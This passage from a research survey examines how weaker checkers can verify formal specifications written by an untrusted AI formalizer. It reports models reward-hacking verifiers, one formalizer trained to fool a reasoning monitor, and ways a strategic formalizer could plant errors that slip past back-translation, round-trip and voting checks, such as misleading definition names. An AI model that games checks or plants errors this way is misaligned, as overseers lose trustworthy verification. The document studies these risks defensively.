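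The study covers two models from 2025 and fairly simple logic problems. Its conclusions about unfaithful translation in one pass rest on 29 wrong answers and four FOLIO problems with proofs in both directions. Kim and colleagues didn't try stronger adversarial prompts. A model might behave differently if told that it would gain from a finished proof and that a weak reviewer would read the translation.

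### What models learn when a finished proof earns a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward, so it can supply the pressure that was missing from those prompts. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language in which an automatic verifier checks that code meets its accompanying specification. The tasks came with specifications already written. A program earned 1 if it met its specification, 0.1 if it built but did not meet it, and nothing if the model had altered the specification or switched off the verifier. During training, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

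Tan then read the model's programs for five held-out tasks and found that some earned the full reward without solving the problem. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification only required a non-negative answer, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another task, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the required answer, and the model's program called it. Tan calls both *specification hacking*, but they would affect users of the programs differently. The cowbell specification is unsound and accepted a useless program. The farm program returns the answer its specification requires, so the leak mainly made the task a poor test of programming.

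Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every Dafny task in the larger benchmark and kept those with reasonably faithful specifications, limited leakage and some difficulty, which left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. In a new run on these tasks, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247. Part of the drop from 0.581 is probably due to the filter also removing easy tasks.

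In Tan's experiment, the model learned to exploit weak points in the specifications that came with the tasks, which shows that this can result from training without any plan by the model. The experiment doesn't show a model writing a bad specification, and the model earned no reward for changing one.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, come closer to the question, because the model they trained wrote the formal statements itself. They rewarded it only if a statement compiled and an AI judge found it consistent with the English. When they removed the judge, the model quickly learned to give the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. When they kept the judge and removed the compiler, it learned to put sentences from the original problem into its answer, which the judge accepted as consistent. In both cases the formalizer learned to produce unfaithful output because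 it was rewarded for it, and in the second it did so by satisfying an AI checker. Both tricks are crude enough that anyone reading the output would notice, and neither works when the compiler and the judge are used together.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a less obvious loophole in the training of a Lean prover. The reward required the target theorem to stay the same but allowed the model to edit all the Lean code around it. As in the earlier clamp example, rewriting a definition that a theorem uses can change the theorem's meaning. The model exploited the loophole so heavily that its developers fixed the reward and restarted training from an earlier point, after which the cheating largely stopped.

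Models also often write unfaithful specifications for real software. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor was instructed to attack specifications written by models. It rejected between a third and a half of them when the models' task was to synthesize a specification, and close to two thirds when the models did the whole job end to end. We would expect this difference if models weaken specifications to make their own proofs easier. But the end-to-end task is also harder, and the auditor wasn't looking for motives.

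Accidents can produce a similar pattern. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts found the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and a faithful translation would not compile. The system revised the Lean code until it compiled, which silently corrected the student's mistake. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested seven recent formalizers on proofs with a deliberately altered value, symbol or step, and they mostly failed to preserve the alteration. So even if a formalizer's errors fall where a faithful translation would have failed, that isn't enough to show that it mistranslated deliberately to make the proof succeed.

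### Has anyone tested planted errors on a weaker checker?

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they asked or trained a model to plant formalization errors that a weaker checker would miss, and then scored the checker on the formal statements.

Some experiments address part of this question. Before training their formalizer, Huang and colleagues asked an AI model to write wrong translations by adding, removing or altering conditions and conclusions. They then measured how often three AI judges accepted these translations.

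| Judge | School competition problems (miniF2F) | Undergraduate problems (ProofNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.8% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 9.2% |

All three judges did worse on harder mathematics, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted about one in five wrong statements. Huang and colleagues warn that the Qwen model's chance of rejecting all eight wrong candidates would fall to 52.31% on miniF2F and 16.25% on ProofNet. These figures are its rejection rates for single statements raised to the eighth power, so they assume independence, as the earlier calculation with twelve misstatements did.

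However, Huang and colleagues asked only for wrong translations. They don't report asking the model for errors that the judges would miss, showing it the judges' verdicts, or rewarding it when an error passed. Guo and colleagues' altered statements have the same limitation, although they at least stayed close to the original text.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a 7-billion-parameter formalizer to get past a monitor. They rewarded the formalizer whenever its Lean statement compiled, so a theorem that asserts only "True" would earn the reward. They increased the reward when a monitor of about the same size read the formalizer's reasoning and found no sign of cheating. The formalizer learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then submit an unfaithful statement. The monitor's accuracy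 also fell when the formalizer was rewarded only for compiling, but it fell further when the formalizer was rewarded for fooling the monitor as well. Reasoning traces like the one in Case 177 may therefore become less informative after this kind of training.

But the monitor in that experiment never saw the Lean statement. A reviewer who found "True" in place of a theorem would reject it at once, so the result is weak evidence about checkers who compare the English with the formal text. The monitor also wasn't clearly weaker than the formalizer.

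In a test described in *Theoria* (2026), researchers planted 24 errors in informal proofs. Judges that examined the proofs step by step caught all 24, while a judge that read each proof as a whole missed two. Both were hidden premises, the informal counterpart of GPT-5's fabricated axioms. The test involved no formalization and wasn't about weaker checkers.

For software, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an argument but no experiment. It considers AI agents that write programs to check a solver's certificates, each meant to prove that a logical formula has no solution. The specification requires only that the formula has no solution whenever the program accepts a certificate. A program could meet this requirement and still reject valid certificates when a secret trigger appears, or leak its input through an extra output channel. The researchers didn't build either backdoor, so nobody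 has measured whether a reviewer of the specification would notice what it leaves out.

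## Does translating the formal statement back into English expose a planted error?

With back-translation, a weak checker only has to compare the original English with an English description of the formal statement. *FMC* (2025) checks formalized competition problems this way and gives the usual argument that language models are better at describing Lean than at writing it, and that comparing two English statements is fairly simple. But an error in the formal statement can disappear in translation, so that the wrong statement appears consistent with its source, as *FormalRx* (2026) warns.

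With a dishonest formalizer, much depends on who writes the description.

### When the formalizer explains its own work

A checker who asks the formalizer what its statement means may get a false answer. The planted sorting specification requires only that the output be sorted and have the same *set* of elements as the input, but the formalizer can write "The output is sorted and contains each value exactly as often as the input does." This matches the requirement but not the specification, and a checker who can't read the formal text has no way of noticing the difference.

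A formalizer can describe a specification with a planted error in the same English it would use for a faithful one, so its explanation gives the checker no independent evidence about which specification it has. The explanation can still reveal an honest misunderstanding, since a model that misread the request will often describe its misreading accurately. But relying on the explanation means trusting the formalizer completely, because it controls both the formal text and the English.

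### A separate reader who hasn't seen the requirement

It is safer to have a different, trusted model write the description without showing it the original English. Nada Amin built a tool called claimcheck that works this way during a hackathon in February 2026. According to Fernanda Graciolli's announcement, *New open tool*, claimcheck is meant to narrow the gap between what a proof guarantees and what people wanted it to guarantee.

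The tool checks Dafny lemmas against the English requirements that someone has matched them to. Claude Haiku, a small model, describes each lemma without seeing the requirement, because a reader who already knew the requirement might find it in the lemma even if it wasn't there. Claude Sonnet, a larger model, then compares the description with the requirement and either confirms or disputes the match.

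Socket's page for *claimcheck* reports results on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas from five projects. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately bogus: tautologies, lemmas whose conclusions were too weak, and lemmas that covered too few cases. With one model describing the lemma and another comparing that description with the requirement, the tool gave the right verdict in 104 of 108 judgements over three runs (96.3%). A single model doing both steps in one prompt was right on 31 of 36 pairs (86.1%). Claude Code, a coding agent that was given everything at once, was right on 25 (69.4%), fewer than the 28 that a tool would get right by confirming every pair.

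The developers credit the separation with preventing anchoring. They may be right, but the three versions also differed in their models, prompts and batching, and the two weaker ones ran only once. The three runs included 24 judgements on bogus lemmas, so with four mistakes, the tool could have missed the error in anywhere from none to a sixth of those judgements. There is also no sign that anyone chose the bogus lemmas to be hard for Haiku to detect.

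Here people have to trust the reader and the comparer. The formalizer no longer writes the English description, but it still writes everything the reader sees. One example on the page pairs the requirement "The counter value is always non-negative" with a lemma named CounterNonNegative, which assumes Inv(m) and concludes that m ≥ 0. The name nearly repeats the requirement, and the example doesn't include the definition of Inv. If the formalizer had defined Inv as a condition that no counter satisfies, Dafny would verify the lemma, but the lemma would guarantee nothing. The reader would probably still write that any counter satisfying the invariant is non-negative.

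The faulty sorting specification can pass the check even without a misleading name. A separate reader might describe it as "sorted, with the same elements as the input". This description is fair, because "the same elements" can mean either that two sets have equal members or that two lists are rearrangements of each other. The requirement leads the comparer to take the phrase in the second sense, so it misses that the specification allows duplicates to be lost.

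### Translating into logic a second time

A vague description can still reveal the error if someone translates it back into logic. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) does this in a method called *round-trip verification*, which uses three separate model calls that share no memory. One call formalizes the English, another describes the result in English, and a third formalizes that description. The translation passes if the solver Z3 finds the two formulas equivalent, meaning that no situation makes one true and the other false.

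Suppose the second call describes the planted specification as "sorted, with the same elements as the input". This description leaves unclear whether repeated values must be kept. Specifications of sorting normally require a rearrangement of the input, so the third call will probably write a clause that counts how often each value occurs. If it does, the two formulas disagree about the input [2,2,1], because only the planted one accepts [1,2] as an output. The disagreement reveals the error because the third call supplied the right meaning from general knowledge of sorting.

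Now suppose the second call is more precise and returns "sorted, and a value occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input". The third call translates this accurately and produces the set condition again. The solver finds the formulas equivalent, and the planted specification passes because both later translations are accurate.

Let x be the original English, y its formalization, and y′ the formalization of the description of y. The solver compares only y and y′. If the second and third calls preserve meaning, y′ is equivalent to y whether or not y is faithful to x. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first call drops a condition and the third reproduces the omission, the check passes although both formulas are wrong.

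Someone therefore also has to compare the description with the original English. This comparison works best with a precise description, but the solver's comparison works best with a vague one.

| Description of the planted specification | Compared with the requirement | Second formalization | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorted, with the same elements as the input" | Looks right | Counts each value | Finds a difference on [2,2,1] |
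| "Sorted, with the same elements as the input" | Looks right | Uses sets again | Equivalent |
| "Sorted, and a value occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input" | An attentive checker can see the difference | Uses sets again | Equivalent |

Let q be the chance that the description is precise, c the chance that the checker then notices the difference, and r the chance that a vague description leads the third call to restore the count. Using both comparisons exposes the error with probability

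qc + (1 − q)r.

If q is 50%, c is 90% and r is 80% (illustrative figures), comparing the English catches the error 45% of the time, the solver catches it 40% of the time, and together they catch it 85% of the time.

But the formalizer can influence these chances. It could put the set condition inside a helper function called SameElements, which the reader will probably translate as "the same elements". The third call needs the same vocabulary as the first for the solver to compare their formulas, so it will probably use SameElements too. Both formulas then contain the same bad definition, and the solver finds them equivalent.

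The people who run the check must trust the second and third calls, the vocabulary, and whoever interprets a disagreement. If the third call uses a much weaker model, that model's own mistakes will also cause false alarms.

### The Texas study

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.2, using the same model for all three translations. They gave the models a fixed vocabulary for each code, so the formalizer could not define its own terms.

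When the formulas differed, the system called the model again to examine both English texts and both formulas and name the earliest step that had gone wrong. The system then redid that step and the ones after it, for up to three rounds.

To test whether passing indicated faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the model on each original rule and its description in both directions, and counted the rule as having drifted if the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory.

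| Rules | Model | Passed before repair | Passed after repair | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 of 150 | 128 of 150 | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 92 of 150 | 124 of 150 | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 of 77 | 66 of 77 | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 51 of 76 | 60 of 76 | 20.0% | 37.5% |

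After repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed as among rules that passed. Some of the failing groups are tiny (the 45.5% drift rate in one group is five rules out of eleven). But drift was also more common among failing rules overall before repair, when the groups were larger (24.1%, compared with 15.1% of passing rules).

So the solver's verdict is informative when the formalizer is honest. But the drift measure compares English with English, so it misses defects that don't appear in the description, like the lost duplicates. It also leaves out the small model's "weakened" label, the category closest to a planted weak specification. Across all the repair methods, this label was about as common among passing rules (10.7%) as among failing ones (9.7%).

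One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had a detail wrong, so most of the failures in this sample were false alarms. None of the 25 was badly wrong, so the sample can't show how often the check catches a serious error.

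The solver never uses the original English, so failing rules probably drifted more because some rules are hard to translate in either direction. The rules that no repair method could fix had nested conditions, exceptions or thresholds that depended on another quantity, or they needed a term missing from the vocabulary. A model that mistranslates such a rule into logic is likely to have trouble translating it back. But the formalizer can plant an error in an easy rule, where the later steps will go smoothly and the formulas will agree.

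The repair step can also let a planted error through, because it is meant to make the two formulas agree. Suppose the solver has found the difference on [2,2,1]. If the diagnosing model attributes the difference to the original formalization, the formalizer has to try again. If it attributes the difference to a vague description, the system writes a more precise one, the third call reproduces the set condition, and the planted specification passes.

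About three quarters of Claude's diagnoses on the traffic rules placed the error in one of the two later steps, where a repair leaves the original formalization unchanged. The researcher and the system agreed on the faulty step for seven of the 11 failing rules in the human check. GPT-5.2 placed the error in the original formalization in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses, largely because it was instructed to examine that step first. If the formalizer is untrusted, a person or a trusted model should examine the solver's counterexample before any repair begins, and the formalizer should take no part in the diagnosis.

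### Why English hides the error

Ordinary words such as "same" and "equals" can stand for several formal conditions, so a reader can't tell from a description that uses one of these words which condition the formal text contains. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, give an example with a Java method that inserts an element into a list. The English assertion is that, if the index is valid, the value at that index after insertion will be the inserted element. One candidate translation compared the two values in a way that fails when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for a missing object.

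In a model's description of this candidate, the element at the index "equals the inserted element". An AI judge gave the description a perfect score, the same as for the correct translation. The model was instructed to mention every null case, but the candidate's fault was that it had no null case. Automated tests of the code caught the fault.

Other faults arise only from several clauses together. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement whose hypotheses contradict each other. A search for contradictions flagged it, but every other check missed it, including the check on meaning. The assumptions in the earlier olympiad inequality also sound reasonable when read separately. An accurate English translation of such a statement contains the contradiction, but the checker still has to notice that the assumptions can't all hold.

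Weak readers also rely too much on names and comments. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed parts of programs without changing what the programs did. Models often answered according to what the misleading names suggested, and neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning they tried fixed this. *CodeCrash* (2025) found that models readily trusted plausible comments, especially when the task was too complex to reason through. Larger and newer models were more robust, but a weak checker may be a smaller or older model. Both studies used ordinary code, but formal specifications also contain names and comments.

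A trick like the one that fooled Huang and colleagues' AI judge can also fool a back-translator. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) trained a small formalizer by rewarding it when a fixed back-translator's English resembled the original. Average similarity on unseen problems from the same collection rose from 0.513 to 0.669. But the formalizer sometimes wrote "Lean" so close to English that the back-translator repeated the original statement word for word, which earned a perfect reward regardless of the quality of the formal text.

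Nobody knows how much of the gain came from such cases. The reward also didn't require the output to compile, and most text of that kind presumably wouldn't. But Lean ignores comments and allows descriptive names, so a formalizer could use either to show the reader the original English in code that still compiles.

### Defences and their costs

Removing comments takes little effort and can't change what a proof establishes. Huang and colleagues removed them before their AI judge compared a Lean statement with the English. A later variant of Amin's tool, which Socket lists as *lemmascript-claimcheck*, hides the English contract beside the code from the model that describes the formal contract. The checker may lose an honest explanation of an unusual convention, but this is a minor drawback.

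Software can also replace the names the formalizer chose with neutral ones, so that SameElements becomes P1 and CounterNonNegative becomes L1. The reader then can't guess the meaning from the name. However, Shen and colleagues found that models generally did worse when names were less informative or misleading. A weak reader will therefore misdescribe more faithful statements, and the checker will reject some of them. Names from a trusted library can stay, since the formalizer didn't choose them.

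Neutral names help only if the reader also has the definitions. *Unfolding* replaces a term with its definition, so that SameElements(input, output) becomes "for every value v, v is in the input if and only if v is in the output". A reader is much less likely to mistake this for a claim that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Unfolding Inv would show the reader its condition, but the reader would still have to work out that no counter can satisfy it.

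Unfolding makes a statement with many layers of new definitions long and hard to read, even if it stops at terms from a trusted library. Shebzukhov's trained formalizer had its lowest similarity scores in calculus (0.516) and its highest in number theory (0.722), and Shebzukhov attributes such differences partly to the longer and more complex Lean that continuous mathematics needs. The fixed vocabulary in the Texas study avoids the problem because the formalizer defines nothing. But someone has to build the vocabulary, which had nearly 200 terms, and a rule may need a term that isn't in it.

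Liu and colleagues first used a language model to judge whether the description and the original were equivalent, but it was too sensitive to differences in phrasing. They replaced this with a clause-by-clause comparison, in which an AI judge checks that every substantive clause of the original appears in the description and that the description adds nothing unjustified. The judge gives a score from −1 to 1. The system averages eight such scores and accepts the translation if the average is at least 0.6. Each candidate therefore takes one call for the description and eight for the comparison.

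The paper measured how often each method scores a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would get 0.5. The paper's clause-by-clause comparison got 0.659 overall, though it wasn't better on every dataset. Simple back-translation got 0.610 and a judge that read the formal text directly got 0.622, so simple back-translation gave no advantage over reading the formal text, at least for a model that could read it.

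The threshold also let many errors through. On the largest dataset, 85.3% of one model's first attempts were correct, as were 88.1% of all its candidates that reached the threshold. If its candidates overall were correct about as often as its first attempts, the check accepted roughly three quarters of the wrong ones. It rejected fewer than 1% of the correct ones, so it is better suited to keeping good translations than to stopping planted errors.

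Clause-by-clause comparison should expose a sorting specification that omits the requirement about elements, a kind of omission that can go undetected in a round trip. It helps less with the planted specification, which, like the faithful one, has one clause about order and another about elements. Liu and colleagues also told their judge to ignore fine-grained details and concentrate on the overall logical structure. The difference between a set and a list with repetitions is such a detail. A stricter judge would probably bring back many of the false alarms over phrasing.

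## How much does agreement among several formalizers prove?

A weak checker can also compare a formal statement with other formalizations of the same English. A solver makes the comparison, so nobody has to read the logic or rely on an English description of it. When several formalizations turn out to mean the same thing, how much that proves about their correctness depends on who made them and how often those formalizers make the same mistake.

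### Who supplies the formalizations

The easiest way to get several formalizations is to sample one model repeatedly. If that model is the untrusted formalizer, agreement among its samples proves nothing about faithfulness. It can write the planted sorting specification ten times with different variable names and clause orders, and a solver will correctly report that all ten are equivalent. Using separate sessions doesn't solve the problem, because the same model given the same prompt may plant the same error each time.

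At least one trusted model has to formalize the English without seeing any of the untrusted version, including its names and comments. The checker then uses the solver to test whether the trusted and untrusted versions are equivalent.

Several judges voting on one formalization are a weaker safeguard, because they all read the same formal text. A misleading name such as SameElements can fool every judge at once, while a trusted formalizer working alone never sees the name. Judges also make the same mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. In the two-judge vote that Guo and colleagues tested, both judges accepted the same altered statement more than five times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

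Votes among judges can look more reliable than they are when most of the statements are faithful. In Zhang and colleagues' second batch of 59 outputs, both AI judges accepted 46, and a majority of human reviewers agreed with 44 of those. Together with the earlier sample of 70, that makes 111 of 116, or 95.7%. But the reviewers considered 47 of the 59 faithful, so a judge who accepted everything would have been right about 80% of the time. The unfaithful outputs that compiled are a better test of whether the judges catch errors, but there were only six, and the judges accepted two of them.

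### Counting votes by meaning

Two formalizations can look different and mean the same thing, so counting identical texts would miss much of the agreement. In *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead use software to test pairs of candidates for logical equivalence and group equivalent candidates into *equivalence classes*. *Plurality voting* then selects the largest class, even if it contains fewer than half of the candidates.

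*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this goes wrong. In the programming task HumanEval/135, the program must return the last position in a list at which an element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Counting from 0, the answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1, because 0 is smaller than 6.

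A correct specification accepts −1 only when no such position exists. The most common wrong specification leaves out that condition, so it is complete but unsound, accepting either the right position or −1 for every list. Dai and colleagues drew 30 samples from the model Qwen3.6-Flash. Eight had this wrong meaning and five were correct, so plurality voting chose the wrong specification. Under that specification, a program that stops searching one position too early, and so returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], would get a valid certificate.

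Now suppose that Qwen3.6-Flash is the trusted model and a stronger, untrusted model submits a specification for this task. One random trusted sample would match the common wrong specification 27% of the time and the correct one only 17% of the time. In general, let c be the chance that a trusted sample is correct and s the chance that it contains the particular error submitted. If the submission is either correct or has that error, a match multiplies the odds that it is correct by

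c / s.

Here the factor is 5/8, so a checker who thought the two submissions equally likely beforehand should give the correct one a probability of only 38% after a match. Accepting a submission that matches any of ten samples doesn't help either, because the wrong specification would match at least once about 96% of the time and the correct one about 84%.

A strategic formalizer would choose the error with the largest s, which is the trusted model's most common mistake on that task. An independent trusted formalizer still restricts it to errors that the trusted model also makes. If the trusted model formalizes the sorting requirement correctly 80% of the time and writes the set condition 1% of the time (illustrative figures), a planted set condition would almost always fail to match, and a match would multiply the odds that the specification is correct by 80.

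Errors like the one in HumanEval/135 also occur in practical rules. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, had Claude Opus 4.6 formalize 64 rules for configuring Amazon's cloud services. For 44 rules, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert compared the selected formula with the cloud service's behavior on deployed configurations, both permitted and forbidden. Plurality voting selected a formula that was too weak for five of these 20 rules. The accuracy figures cover only the 20 rules, so they don't measure how often all the candidates agreed on a wrong formula.

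One rule requires logging for all methods in a particular service. Of the ten candidate formalizations, four required logging for any methods present, three also required at least one method to exist, and three had other meanings. The group of four won the vote, but it was too weak, because the expert read the rule as also forbidding a configuration with no methods.

Acar and Goldweber instead order the candidates from strong to weak, using the fact that some imply others. At each step, a model decides whether the extra cases that the weaker candidate allows still satisfy the English. This method selected a safe formula for all 20 rules. When the same model judged each candidate separately, it selected an unsafe formula for five rules and rejected every candidate for another six. But one model both wrote and judged the candidates, so it could misread a rule the same way twice. In a larger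 set of 152 statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe selections by hand, but they checked only cases that an AI judge had flagged.

For software, an engineer can also avoid choosing between two specifications by requiring the program to meet both. A wrong program then passes only if both specifications allow what it does, so if the trusted model's specification is sound, a weak one from the untrusted model can't let it through. But the program must also meet any mistaken extra demand in either specification.

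### Why separate attempts share mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *multi-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same requirements, the programs run side by side, and a voter compares their outputs. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million.

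In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and each program had to pass 200 tests. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already run on several million inputs.

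Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Advocates of multi-version programming later disputed the result, arguing that a better development process would keep shared errors rare.

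About half of the faults were shared by two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

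*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Type-checking the output of several formalizers has a similar trade-off. It removes errors such as a name that one model has invented, but leaves errors such as a boundary case that several models have misread.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

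chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate of joint failure we would expect if the failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so otherwise joint failures are more common than that. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the spread of difficulty they assumed, it takes 17 programs.

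On any input where more than half of the programmers fail, adding programs makes the majority vote worse. The same holds for formalizations, with requirements in place of inputs. Suppose 90% of requirements are easy and 10% are hard, and a trusted model has a 5% chance of getting each easy one wrong and a 60% chance of getting each hard one wrong. Suppose also that its wrong attempts at a requirement all contain the same mistake. A single attempt is wrong 10.5% of the time. A majority vote of five is wrong 6.9% of the time, but with very many attempts the rate rises to 10%, because the vote gets every hard requirement wrong.

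These averages assume that the requirements weren't chosen to defeat the check. A strategic formalizer would plant its errors in the hard requirements, where the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

Both works count programs that fail on the same input, even if they fail in different ways. Formalizers produce equivalent wrong statements only if they make the same mistake, which is rarer than failing on the same input. How often language models make the same mistake has to be measured.

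### Does agreement between language models predict correctness?

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary question answering. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its default response. As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Resampling is therefore less likely to reveal a larger model's mistakes.

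A method that flagged answers whose samples disagreed did no better, or only slightly better, than chance at finding these consistent errors, which is almost inevitable because the samples agree. Using a different model helps more, since only 9.6% of the consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B were also consistent errors for Llama3.1-70B.

Other studies found much more overlap between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law (2026)*, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The 87% isn't directly comparable with the 9.6%, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, and these had few wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% requires the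 second model to make the same mistake in every sample.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Replacing a weak trusted formalizer with a better one should raise c, the chance that it is right, but may also make its remaining mistakes more like those of other strong models.

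Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, tested agreement directly as a measure of confidence. Participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 samples from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question. The more a model's samples agreed, the more likely the most common answer was to be right, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. (A correlation of 1 would mean that agreement ranked the answers perfectly.)

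GPT-4.1 did worst. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was about as accurate. An exploratory comparison also found that GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, at least for the two smaller of the three Claude models tested.

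For each model, agreement was a better sign of correctness on mathematics problems, where the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, than on science questions with four options. Two wrong formalizations can differ in far more ways than two wrong answers to a four-option question. Agreement between formalizers may therefore be stronger evidence of correctness than Ding's worst figures suggest, although those figures come from different models and tasks.

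### Writing the same requirement in two languages

Dai and colleagues tried to make shared mistakes less likely by having a model formalize a requirement in two artificial languages, which they call *contrapuntal languages*. The two languages can express the same specifications but build them from different pieces.

The model first writes ten ordinary specifications, called seeds. Software cuts the seeds into fragments, which become the vocabulary of the two languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every seed, but no seed has the same structure in both. For example, the formula "if p, then q" might combine two constructs in the first language ("if p, then …" and q) and three in the second ("if …, then …", p and q).

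The model then writes ten specifications in each language. Both languages consist only of abbreviations for ordinary logic, so software can expand them and the solver Z3 can compare the results. The method accepts a specification only if Z3 proves it equivalent to one written in the other language. This is meant to keep the model from repeating a familiar formula, because it has to work out how to express the requirement twice. Wrong seeds are useful too, because they often contain correct fragments. On HumanEval/135, both languages included fragments that restrict when the program may return −1, and the method accepted the correct specification.

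Dai and colleagues compared this with plurality voting and with the round-trip check of Amrollahi and colleagues on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. Each method could use 30 model responses per task. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the results of a reference program and rejected every buggy variant of that program. The table gives the share of accepted specifications that were correct when Z3 had to confirm every reference result.

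| Tasks | Model | Round trip | Plurality voting | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 23.8% | 35.6% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, no thinking | 53.6% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 70.6% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 26.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, no thinking | 32.6% | 43.7% | 55.6% |
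| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 41.1% | 57.9% | 63.9% |

The two languages did best in five of the six rows. Dai and colleagues report average relative gains of 12.0% (about 5 percentage points) on HumanEval+ and 42.9% (about 14 percentage points) on LiveCodeBench over the best other method for each model. Around four in ten accepted specifications still failed the correctness test, some perhaps only because Z3 ran out of time.

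Among the accepted specifications, those that allowed all the reference results rejected 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench. For the best other method, the figures were 92.8% and 78.3%.

To test whether the artificial languages made errors less alike, Dai and colleagues counted how many pairs of wrong specifications were equivalent. On HumanEval+, 25.23% of the pairs were equivalent when the model wrote both specifications in ordinary logic, and 21.88% still were when it wrote one in each artificial language. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell proportionally more, from 10.07% to 5.72%. Most of the wrong specifications that the method accepted were for tasks where none of the seeds was correct.

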